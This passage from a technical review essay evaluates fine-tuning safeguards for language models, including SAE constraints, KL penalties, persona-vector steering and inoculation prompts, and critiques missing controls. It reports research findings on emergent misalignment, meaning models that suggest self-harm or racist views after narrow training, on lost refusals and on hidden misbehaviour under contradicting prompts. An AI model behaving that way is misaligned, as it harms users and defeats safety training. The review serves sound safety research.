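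*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) argues that this kind of effect explains the success of other special starting points, which take their directions from the model's own weights. According to *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), that work nearly matched those gains using perpendicular directions that were not drawn from the weights, scaled to produce updates of similar size. SAILS lacks this control. However, the evidence concerns task performance and might not carry over to refusals.

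The initial scale in SAILS is also small. A direction of length one in 2,304 dimensions has entries of about 0.02, so the entries of $A$ start at about 0.002. The AdamW optimizer changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, here 0.00005, so plain LoRA could reach entries of that size in about 40 steps, out of about 3,600 in one pass through the data. A head start this short seems a weak explanation for a gain of 9 points, whether the advantage lies in the size of the initial entries or in meaningful directions, since training can overwrite those directions equally fast. Repeated runs would be a sensible first check, because the published tables have no error bars.

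Training moved the subspace a long way from its start, by an average of 41 degrees in Gemma-2-2B and 54 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, the model with the best safety result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far anyone can interpret the final directions. The labels of the original SAE features therefore describe the directions at the start of training.

A theorem in the paper supports SAEs less strongly than it seems to. It assumes that safety depends on $r$ directions and compares two ways of finding them. The SAE method returns $r$ directions, while the method without an SAE returns only the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe answers, and so misses the other $r-1$. The error of $\sqrt{r-1}$ that the theorem gives for the second method follows solely from the number of directions it misses. The theorem doesn't cover methods that look for $r$ directions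 in the original activations, which would not face the same limit. It also assumes that the SAE's directions are close to the true ones, which Korznikov and colleagues found to be a poor assumption for several SAE designs.

Some of the answers that illustrate SAILS's safety are barely coherent. When asked how to smuggle drugs, the model asks about the user's favourite superhero and then apologizes several times. Wang and colleagues count changing the subject as refusal. SAILS scored about as well as plain LoRA on tests of general ability, but those tests are multiple-choice and don't measure the quality of written answers.

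Anyone replicating the work would first have to determine which layers each method trained. The paper puts the adapter for one layer at about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters and the total for each method at 0.24 percent, which suggests twelve layers instead of four.

### Constraining weights and activations together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, posted April 2026) introduces coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC), which combine a constraint on weights with one on SAE features. The method is meant to keep a chat model's internal responses to harmful prompts unchanged while the model learns a harmless task.

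For the weights, they run harmful prompts through the original model and collect the inputs to one matrix in each protected layer as the columns of $X$. They decompose $XX^\top$ and keep the directions along which these inputs hardly vary. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto those directions, then $\Pi X\approx 0$, and replacing the update $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W\,\Pi$ gives

$$(W+\Delta W\,\Pi)X\approx WX.$$

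The layer's response to those inputs stays almost the same, however large the update is. Ponkshe and colleagues instead tested projections that restrict a layer's output directions, using directions computed from differences between weights. Their negative result therefore doesn't settle whether CWAC's constraint works.

For the activations, Peng and colleagues train an SAE mostly on harmful prompts that the model refuses and select 100 features linked to refusals. During fine-tuning, they keep running harmful prompts through the model and add a penalty,

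$$\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\|\mathbf z_b-\mathbf z_b^{0}\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf z_b$ and $\mathbf z_b^0$ are the current and original values of the selected features on prompt $b$, and $B$ is the number of harmful prompts in the batch.

In the main experiments, this reduced the share of harmful answers from 52.5 to 10.8 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 66.0 to 9.8 percent for Llama-3-8B, with no loss of task accuracy. The authors also tested each constraint alone. These are the percentages of harmful answers, averaged over three tasks from the paper's individual results:

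| Model | No constraint | Weights only | SAE features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The weight constraint uses no SAE, and it alone produces 37 of the 40 points of safety gained on average. Adding the SAE features improves safety by 2 to 7 points on three models and worsens it by about 5 on Mistral-7B. These differences are hard to trust without error bars, since Llama-3-8B with no constraint gave 66.0 percent harmful answers in the main experiments and 52.2 percent in this one.

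The SAE features seem to help the model learn the task. Adding them to the weight constraint raised average task accuracy by 4 to 5 points on every model, slightly above unconstrained fine-tuning. A further restriction that raises accuracy on new examples may well be acting as an ordinary regularizer.

The paper's theoretical argument is about size. For a layer with weights $W_0$ and input $\mathbf h_0$, it bounds the change in output by roughly

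$$c\,\big(\|W_0\|\,\|\Delta\mathbf h\|+\|\Delta W\|\,\|\mathbf h_0\|\big),$$

where $\Delta\mathbf h$ is the change in the input and $c$ depends on the layer's activation function. Any method that keeps $\Delta W$ and $\Delta\mathbf h$ small satisfies the bound equally well, whether or not it knows anything about safety. Nor are the two quantities independent. For a fixed prompt, a layer's input can change only because fine-tuning changed the weights of earlier layers, so small enough weight changes throughout the network would keep both terms small.

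Peng and colleagues compared CWAC with five other defences, but they didn't test a random projection, a random set of SAE features or a penalty on all the activations. A random projection of the same rank would be a weak control for the weight constraint, because if harmful prompts mostly use 1,000 of 11,008 input directions, removing 1,000 random ones would leave about 91 percent of their input energy. A better control would compute $\Pi$ from ordinary text. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts share many of their main activation directions, so this control might preserve refusals nearly as well. If it did, the weight constraint's benefit would come from protecting the directions the model uses most, whatever the topic.

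The most useful comparison for the SAE penalty is a plain KL penalty on the same harmful prompts, which would use the same information about what the model should refuse but no SAE features. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the SAE contributes anything beyond the harmful prompts.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) provides similar evidence. Its method, GuardSpace, combines a projection computed from harmful prompts with a special starting point for LoRA. The full method had a harmfulness score of 3.6, which rose to 5.2 without the special starting point and to 52.0 without the projection. The projection clearly accounts for most of the reduction in harmfulness, but removing it doesn't show whether a projection computed from something other than harmful prompts would have worked as well.

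### An SAE penalty compared with ordinary ones

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, May 2026) compares its method with ordinary penalties, which the safety studies do not do. The paper presents the method, SAE-FT, as a regularizer. SAE-FT fine-tunes CLIP's image network on ImageNet photographs and aims to keep it accurate on altered versions of the test, such as sketches.

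They train an SAE on the original network and then leave it fixed. Let $\Delta\mathbf r$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to an image's representation, and let $\Delta\mathbf s$ be the change in its SAE features. With $W_d$ as the SAE's decoder, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1\|\Delta\mathbf r-W_d\Delta\mathbf s\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,\text{inactive before}}|s_k|,$$

where $p$ is the number of features. The left term discourages changes that the SAE can't describe. The right term discourages features that were inactive for that image in the original network. The network can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active.

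The ordinary penalties in the comparison act directly on $\Delta\mathbf r$ or restrict it to the 16 principal components, the directions along which the original representations vary most.

| Penalty | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on four altered tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| L1 | 82.8 | 64.3 |
| L2 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| Principal components | 82.6 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 |

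SAE-FT gains 5.5 points on the altered tests, and a plain L2 penalty gains 5.4, a difference Morelli and colleagues call marginal. In their run with a slightly stronger penalty, SAE-FT matches L2's ImageNet accuracy of 82.8 percent and averages 64.7 percent on the altered tests, 0.2 points more than L2. That advantage comes from a single run, and repeated runs vary by about 0.1 points.

The SAE also has to suit the task. The researchers tried four other combinations of dictionary size and number of active features, and the average on the altered tests fell to between 60.7 and 62.4 percent, well below plain L2. They didn't retune the penalty for these SAEs, so a poorly set strength may explain part of the drop. Still, a developer who picked one of these SAEs and kept the default settings would have done better with plain L2, which uses no SAE.

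The strongest evidence for the features comes from iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that the original CLIP network classifies badly. On photographs unlike those in training, SAE-FT had an F1 score of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for L2 and 35.6 for unconstrained fine-tuning. A plausible reason for the advantage is that an L2 penalty holds the network near representations that don't suit the task, while SAE-FT lets it reweight the features it already has. However, SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 points between runs. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, SAE-FT and L2 tied.

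SAE-FT changes the network in a more readable way than plain L2 does. On average, 78 percent of an image's active features stayed the same under SAE-FT, compared with 67 percent under L2 and 19 percent without a penalty. The measurement uses the same SAE as the training penalty, so some of this advantage is built in. L2 also kept the network readable by another measure, the share of variance that the original SAE leaves unexplained. This was 22 percent before fine-tuning, 23 percent after L2 and 25 percent after SAE-FT.

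Morelli and colleagues didn't test a random dictionary. This test could hardly change the conclusion on ImageNet, since L2 already accounts for nearly all of the gain. It would be worth running on iWildCam, because a random dictionary would also allow some large changes while penalizing others, and would differ from theirs only in which changes it allows.

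## Checking that a safeguard blocks only harmful learning

Comparing runs of equal strength shows whether a constraint protects a model better than an ordinary regularizer, but not what else the model failed to learn.

Selectivity is the degree to which a safeguard blocks unwanted learning while leaving other learning intact. Let $U$ be a score for an unwanted behaviour and $W$ a score for a useful skill. An experimenter measures both before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the safeguard, and computes

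$$\text{blocked}=\frac{U_{\text{ordinary}}-U_{\text{safeguard}}}{U_{\text{ordinary}}-U_{\text{before}}},\qquad \text{kept}=\frac{W_{\text{safeguard}}-W_{\text{before}}}{W_{\text{ordinary}}-W_{\text{before}}}.$$

A general restriction on learning reduces both useful and harmful learning, though not always by the same fraction. Suppose that after $t$ passes through the data a model has learned a fraction $1-e^{-3t}$ of a useful skill and $1-e^{-t}$ of a harmful habit. Stopping after half a pass instead of a full one keeps 82 percent of the useful learning and blocks 38 percent of the harmful learning. Early stopping looks somewhat selective here, even though it uses no information about the habit.

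*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a KL penalty against subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a trait, such as a favourite animal, that the outputs don't mention. As the researchers weakened the penalty, mathematics accuracy levelled off before the trait did. A moderate penalty therefore kept most of the useful learning and blocked much of the trait.

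A targeted safeguard has to outperform an ordinary penalty tested at several strengths. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes one that does, which penalizes drift along a trait's direction only outside a tolerated band. It reduced misaligned answers from 29.6 to 6.5 percent with no loss of task accuracy. A KL penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when it reduced misaligned answers to 20.1 percent, and by 8.8 points when it reduced them to 9.9 percent.

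### Emergent misalignment and preventative steering

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then sometimes suggested self-harm or expressed racist views when asked ordinary questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) mention one possible explanation, that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming harmful on one topic only. If so, a regularizer that only favours small updates could encourage emergent misalignment.

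Preventative steering is a safeguard that uses a persona vector, a direction in the activations associated with a character trait. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to build one for an "evil" trait. The model answers a set of questions once with instructions to be evil and once as a helpful assistant. An automatic judge scores the answers from 0 to 100 for evil, and the researchers keep a question if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the helpful one less. For each layer $\ell$ they average the activations over the words of each answer and subtract:

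$$\mathbf e^{\ell}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf h^{\ell}_{+}(q_i)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf h^{\ell}_{-}(q_i).$$

Here $\mathbf h^{\ell}_{+}(q_i)$ and $\mathbf h^{\ell}_{-}(q_i)$ are the averages for the evil and the helpful answer to question $q_i$, and $N$ is the number of questions kept.

During fine-tuning, the trainer replaces the layer's activations $\mathbf h^{\ell}$ with $\mathbf h^{\ell}+\alpha\,\mathbf e^{\ell}$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The vector stays fixed while the weights change, and the trainer removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model towards evil, the model should learn less evil from the data.

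### Five safeguards on four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues compared this method with four others. Their KL penalty discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from the original model's on the fine-tuning examples themselves. A feature-distance penalty does the same for activations. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is "an evil, malicious assistant" and drops the instruction afterwards. The fourth method mixes in 5 percent safe examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does.

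They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine or security, or on insecure code. GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 general questions and 30 held-out questions on the training topic. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Each entry gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the percentage on the training topic.

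| Safeguard | Legal | Medical | Security | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 1.90 | 0.08 / 2.96 |
| None | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 | 4.01 / 51.60 |
| KL penalty | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 0.38 / 25.69 |
| Persona vector | 1.00 / 3.93 | 0.17 / 29.67 | 1.75 / 6.17 | 0.08 / 51.28 |
| Feature distance | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 | 3.64 / 52.98 |
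| Inoculation prompt | 16.46 / 18.07 | 9.75 / 52.47 | 17.88 / 14.67 | 1.92 / 53.17 |
| Selected safe data | 0.79 / 21.73 | 1.48 / 52.35 | 1.26 / 18.23 | 0.30 / 52.80 |

Kaczér and colleagues want general misalignment to be low and learning on the topic to stay high, because they treat topic learning as a stand-in for whatever a customer wants to teach the model. By that standard, persona vectors did badly on legal data, where they blocked 96 percent of the general misalignment but kept only 17 percent of the topic learning. KL blocked 92 percent and kept 38 percent. On code, persona vectors kept 99 percent of the topic learning and KL kept 47 percent.

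Each of these scores comes from a single run. The paper reports the same KL setting on legal data twice, with scores of 2.21 and 8.73 percent in the main comparison and 2.96 and 9.20 percent in a test of different strengths. The differences give some idea of how much the scores vary.

The test of different strengths also allows a fairer comparison. These are the runs in which the two methods left about the same amount of general misalignment:

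| Data | KL penalty, general / topic | Persona vector, general / topic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 2.96 / 9.20 | 3.38 / 8.93 |
| Security | 2.04 / 6.57 | 2.04 / 7.47 |
| Code | 0.54 / 50.23 | 0.58 / 51.08 |
| Medical | 1.58 / 35.77 | 1.46 / 49.53 |

On legal, security and code data, a KL penalty, which contains no information about evil, preserved about as much topic learning as the persona vector did. The large difference on code in the main comparison came from using the same KL weight, $\lambda=0.1$, on every dataset. With $\lambda=0.03$, KL preserved topic learning on code too. Stronger steering reduced general misalignment on code to 0.08 percent without harming topic learning, but the difference from 0.54 percent is only about 11 answers in 2,400.

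The persona vector has a clear advantage only on the medical data, and the results from the larger Qwen2.5-32B don't confirm it. With the same settings, the persona vector cut medical topic learning in that model from 64.33 to 3.20 percent, while KL cut it to 37.67 percent. The vector probably acted as a stronger constraint in the larger model, and Kaczér and colleagues didn't try other strengths of either method there.

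*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using the slope that relates a trait's expression on the training topic to its expression elsewhere. A safeguard that only slows learning should reduce the trait's expression in both settings and leave the slope roughly unchanged.

The selected safe data did best in the main comparison, without using any features or directions. On legal data, it blocked 97 percent of the general misalignment and kept 96 percent of the topic learning. It left about 15 percent of the general answers incoherent, compared with 6 percent for the persona vector and 23 percent with no safeguard. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object that such tests reward any method that stops a model from applying what it has learned to other topics, even though developers often want a useful skill to carry over.

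The feature-distance penalty hardly restricted learning at any of the five strengths tried, so the results provide little evidence about how stronger penalties would work.

### Harmless tasks

Bad legal advice is itself harmful, so a vector for evil may block a model from learning it for that reason. A low topic score therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is unselective. Harmless tasks are a better test of whether the vector restricts learning in general.

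Kaczér and colleagues built one by changing the meaning of arithmetic signs. If $+$ means multiply and $\times$ means add, then $(4+2)\times(4\div 2)-2$ equals 8 instead of 10. Accuracy on three such variants rose from about zero to between 30 and 38 percent with ordinary fine-tuning and to between 32 and 39 percent with the persona vector, but stayed at 0 or 1 percent with KL. These were also single runs, but the gap between KL and the other two methods is too large to be chance.

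So in supervised fine-tuning, the persona vector is not a general restriction on learning. The KL result is harder to interpret. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad \lambda=0.1.$$

If the original model gives the correct next word fragment a probability of 0.001, this loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model gives it a probability of about 0.97. The penalty should therefore not have stopped the model from learning the new signs. Either the training run ended well short of the minimum or the code effectively weighted the penalty by more than 0.1. Kaczér and colleagues didn't report results for this task with $\lambda=0.03$, which had left topic learning on code intact.

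Training with an evil vector as a safeguard unexpectedly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Over five runs each, accuracy averaged 40.7 percent with no safeguard, 42.5 percent with the vector at strength 1 and 48.9 percent at strength 5. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the vector may act as "a regularizer preventing overfitting". This seems the most natural explanation, since the task has nothing to do with evil, and it would make the vector a hidden regularizer that happens to help. But they didn't train with a random vector of the same size on this or any other task, so the evil content could still matter.

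The results were very different in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics and averaged the results over three runs. Without a safeguard, accuracy rose from 66.33 to 90.66 percent. With the persona vector, accuracy was 66.00 percent at strength 1 and 38.33 percent at strength 5. Accuracy reached 87.66 percent with a mild KL penalty and 91.00 percent with an inoculation prompt.

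This is probably because supervised fine-tuning supplies correct answers, whereas here the model had to produce them itself with the vector present. It answered at most 11 percent of its training questions correctly that way, so it received few rewards for correct answers. A developer who tested selectivity on only one task would prefer the persona vector to KL if that task was sign-swapping, but KL if it was this one.

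### Harmless lessons in harmful data

Real training data may teach something useful and something harmful in the same example. To test a safeguard on such data, Grant and colleagues put every answer in an evil dataset into capital letters. A selective safeguard should let Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learn to write in capitals without learning to be evil. Grant and colleagues measured evil on the judge's scale and capitalization as the percentage of letters in upper case.

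| Steering strength | Evil score | Capital letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

At strength 1, steering blocked a third of the learning of the evil trait and almost none of the learning of capitals. At strength 3, it blocked most of both. Yet Kaczér and colleagues used strength 5 on the same model and layer without impairing the sign-swapping task. Steering therefore seems to spare harmless learning when the whole dataset is harmless, but seems much more likely to block it when the same examples also teach the harmful trait.

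Results from inoculation prompts suggest an explanation. A prompt that asked only for capital letters cut evil to 18 percent of its usual level. Grant and colleagues think a prompt that accounts for part of what the answers teach can keep the model from learning most of the rest. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) similarly reports that inoculating a model against answering in Spanish changed how much it learned to write in capitals. If persona vectors work the same way, an evil vector would account for part of what an evil answer in capitals teaches, but for none of what a sum with altered signs teaches.

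How selective a safeguard appears also depends on when you measure it. With three evil prompts used in rotation, models had learned 9 percent of the usual amount about capitals after one pass through the data and 51 percent after three passes.

Teaching a model new facts is a more practical example, because it can also make the model more willing to invent things. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 recent facts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the facts from about 6 to 93 percent. Accuracy reached 79 percent with just enough steering during training to keep hallucination at its original level. Steering therefore kept about 84 percent of the useful learning while blocking all of the rise in hallucination. When they instead subtracted the vector after training, until hallucination was equally low, accuracy was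 37 percent. Chen and Arditi didn't compare steering with a KL penalty or with fewer passes through the data, so we don't know whether it works better than an ordinary regularizer.

Riché and colleagues included KL in a broader comparison of nine cases, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one case, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. KL had the worst average trade-off, even though they chose the best of three strengths for each case. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting were the best of the existing methods. This result doesn't directly contradict the ties between KL and persona vectors on legal and security data, because the uncertainty is large and the KL penalty was applied to unrelated neutral text.

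### Random vectors and existing traits

Grant and colleagues ran the placebo control that Kaczér and colleagues left out. They replaced the evil vector with a random vector of the same length and fine-tuned on the evil data without capitals. The model still acquired 98 percent of the usual evil score. It acquired 95 percent with a vector for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) scaled to the same length, and about 36 percent with the evil vector.

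Riché and colleagues found the same with a related method. They trained a small set of LoRA weights on the unwanted trait, kept them attached while the model learned its task, and then removed them. Random weights of equal size gave no protection.

A safeguard of this kind therefore needs a relevant direction. But the random vector hardly restricted learning, so it was a much weaker constraint than the evil vector. The comparison shows that adding a vector of the right size isn't enough. It doesn't show that the evil vector is more selective than a well-tuned KL penalty, and on legal and security data it apparently wasn't.

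Another experiment is harder to explain as restricted learning, which alone would have left an existing trait unchanged. Grant and colleagues took a model that already scored 91.7 for evil and continued training it on evil data. The score stayed at about 91 without steering but ended 61 points lower with steering at strength 2. Chen and Arditi likewise found that steering during training on harmless medical answers reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to about zero.

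The gradient explains how this can happen. If a trainer adds $\alpha\mathbf v$ to the activations $\mathbf h_t$ at every position $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\alpha}=\sum_t\Big\langle\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf h_t},\,\mathbf v\Big\rangle.$$

On evil data, as long as increasing the evil vector's strength, $\alpha$, lowers the loss, training pushes the activations further towards evil. Once $\alpha$ passes the point where the loss is lowest, training pushes them back. Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss near $\alpha=0.75$, but their main experiments used 2. At that strength, the vector raised the loss from 3.70 to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. The original idea that the vector leaves the weights with less evil to learn is therefore at best incomplete. At working strengths, training adjusts the weights to counteract the vector, so the finished model leans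 away from evil when the trainer removes the vector.

Experiments that changed the gradient directly support this account. Forcing the gradient's component along the evil direction to point away from evil kept the evil score at 0.5 after one pass, compared with 90.0 with normal training. Doing the same along a random direction gave a score of 91.5. Removing the evil component had almost no effect (89.6), much as removing a persona subspace from the weight gradients had failed to prevent emergent misalignment. But reversing the component can't be the whole mechanism, because steering still gave some protection when Grant and colleagues removed the component during steered training.

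A safeguard may only hide some of the learning it seems to block. Riché and colleagues found that models trained with an inoculation prompt could misbehave when given a later prompt that contradicted it, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." Tests with a single prompt can therefore overstate how much harmful learning a method has blocked.

### A hallucination vector that changed refusals

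Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on the MMLU exam questions. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also preserved refusals. The team fine-tuned three models on data that teach either hallucination or sycophancy, while steering with the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured how often each model complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

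With hallucination data and no steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3 percent of the requests, compared with 4.4 percent at strength 3. The rate fell from 91.2 to 6.3 percent in Qwen2.5-14B and from 61.0 to 22.0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Hallucination changed much less. At strength 1.25, by which point most of the safety gain had occurred, it was still above 96 percent in every model. At strength 3, it was 77 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 95 percent in Llama.

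Sycophancy vectors had smaller effects, which differed between the HarmBench and XSTest benchmarks. In Llama, compliance rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent on HarmBench but fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent on XSTest's unsafe requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench compliance stayed at 48 percent while XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes in Llama may be noise.

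Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so a vector for one trait also changes how readily the model refuses. Grant and colleagues found a clear case of entanglement between other traits. When they trained on sycophantic data, the evil vector at strength 5 cut sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. When they trained on evil data, the sycophancy vector at the same strength cut evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors had similar lengths, so the difference came from their directions.

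Training against the hallucination vector could also make the model more willing to decline in general, because the vector contrasts answers that make things up with more careful ones, some of which probably decline to answer. If so, the model should also refuse more harmless requests. XSTest includes harmless requests that look dangerous, but Tang and colleagues report results only for the unsafe ones.

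A general restriction on learning could also explain part of the result. The hallucination data seem to weaken refusals by themselves, since unsteered Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72 percent of HarmBench requests after hallucination training, compared with 20 percent after sycophancy training. If the model quickly learns to hallucinate but slowly loses its refusals, a mild restriction would protect refusals while leaving hallucination near its maximum. The rise in XSTest compliance with the sycophancy vector doesn't fit this explanation, because weakening the training shouldn't make it do more damage. Entanglement therefore seems more likely to be the main cause, but there is little evidence for it.

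Tang and colleagues tested neither a KL penalty nor a random vector, and either would help to separate the explanations. If a KL penalty that left hallucination above 96 percent also sharply reduced HarmBench compliance, the hallucination vector itself would explain little of that drop. Results from random vectors need careful interpretation, because these vectors can change a trait score by themselves. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which steered models while they generated text, random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels reduced sycophancy in 8 of 10 comparisons. A shuffled-label vector is probably the better control for Tang and colleagues' experiment, because it comes from the same answers as the real vector and, once scaled to the same length, differs mainly in that it doesn't separate hallucinated answers from careful ones.

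## Whether findings from a constrained model hold for an ordinary one

Researchers also constrain models in order to study them, and then apply the findings to unconstrained models. This can mislead them even if nobody claims that the constraint improved safety. A network that has learned less, or that runs with part of its internal information missing, may lack a harmful behaviour or a safeguard that the ordinary network has.

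In some studies, the readable model is a separate network trained under a constraint from the start. In others, it is the ordinary network with some of its activations replaced by a simpler copy, such as an SAE's reconstruction.

### Softmax linear units

An early attempt at a readable language model changed the activation function, which turns each neuron's input into its activation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe the function that they tried at Anthropic:

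$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

A neuron with a large input suppresses the others. In a layer of eight neurons, the input $(4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$ gives an activation of about 3.5 in the first neuron. The input $(2,2,2,2,0,0,0,0)$ has the same length but gives only 0.44 in each of the first four neurons. The layer therefore shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron.

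With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a step called LayerNorm after the new function restored nearly all of the lost performance. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, which gives both patterns in the example the same length again. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that this partly explained the recovery, because spread-out features could pass through as small activations and regain their size afterwards.

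To measure readability, members of the team looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible single explanation for about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU itself may not account for the whole improvement.

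These judgements covered only strong activations, measured before LayerNorm. A team member sorted about a thousand examples for one neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found that weak activations came from unrelated text much more often when measured after LayerNorm than before it. The team warned that looking only at the readable activations could create "a false sense that one understands all the features", and later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure.

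We can therefore infer little about ordinary models from the 60 percent figure, which probably overstates how interpretable SoLU models are too. A useful check would have been to switch off the weak activations after LayerNorm and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test on an ordinary model by switching off its weakest neuron activations.

### Weight-sparse transformers

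Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the weights instead. After each training step, they used hard thresholding to keep a fixed number of the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and lowered this number over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point where one component reads from or writes to another.

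OpenAI trained the models to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task. Each node (a neuron or a single channel of a layer's input or output) got an on/off switch, and training adjusted the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. A node that was switched off stayed at its average activation.

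At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits from the full model badly damaged its performance on the tasks.

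Making a model more readable in this way also makes it less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both prediction and readability. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to a review from November, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), scale and the amount of computation required are still obstacles. Restricting activations may require less computation. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a moderate increase in width could make up for extreme sparsity in a language model with few active neurons per layer.

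Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models on narrow but important tasks, such as deception or refusal, and using the results in safety cases. The loss of capability matters a great deal for that use, because a sparse model that doesn't deceive may have failed to learn how. Comparing it with a dense model that has the same average loss wouldn't rule this out, since rare behaviours hardly affect the average.

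### From a small circuit to a dense model

A circuit is a cut-down version of the sparse model, so it may not correctly describe even that model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, with mixed results on a third. Drori then tried a nonsense task as a placebo, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this task with over 95 percent accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed fewer nodes, but finding a small, accurate circuit is still weak evidence that the model uses it.

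Some nodes also changed their role. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned circuit. An attention head that attended to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly across tokens in the pruned circuit.

The most worrying result for safety is that a pruned circuit can fail on new inputs that the full model usually gets right. Drori pruned a model on sentences with a man's and a woman's name, where the right pronoun refers to the person named first. A circuit can solve these by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing the opposite gender. The second method gives the wrong answer when both names have the same gender, but the full model was still right on 81 percent of such sentences, so it can't have relied on that method. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that failed almost completely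 on these sentences, so they would have been a very poor guide to the full model's behaviour.

LayerNorm again explains part of the problem. Pruning shrinks the activations, and the final LayerNorm scales them back up, so a few nodes can have a much larger effect than they had in the full model. Holding the scale at its original values made the circuits much larger. This change improved performance on same-gender sentences in the larger model but worsened it in the smaller one.

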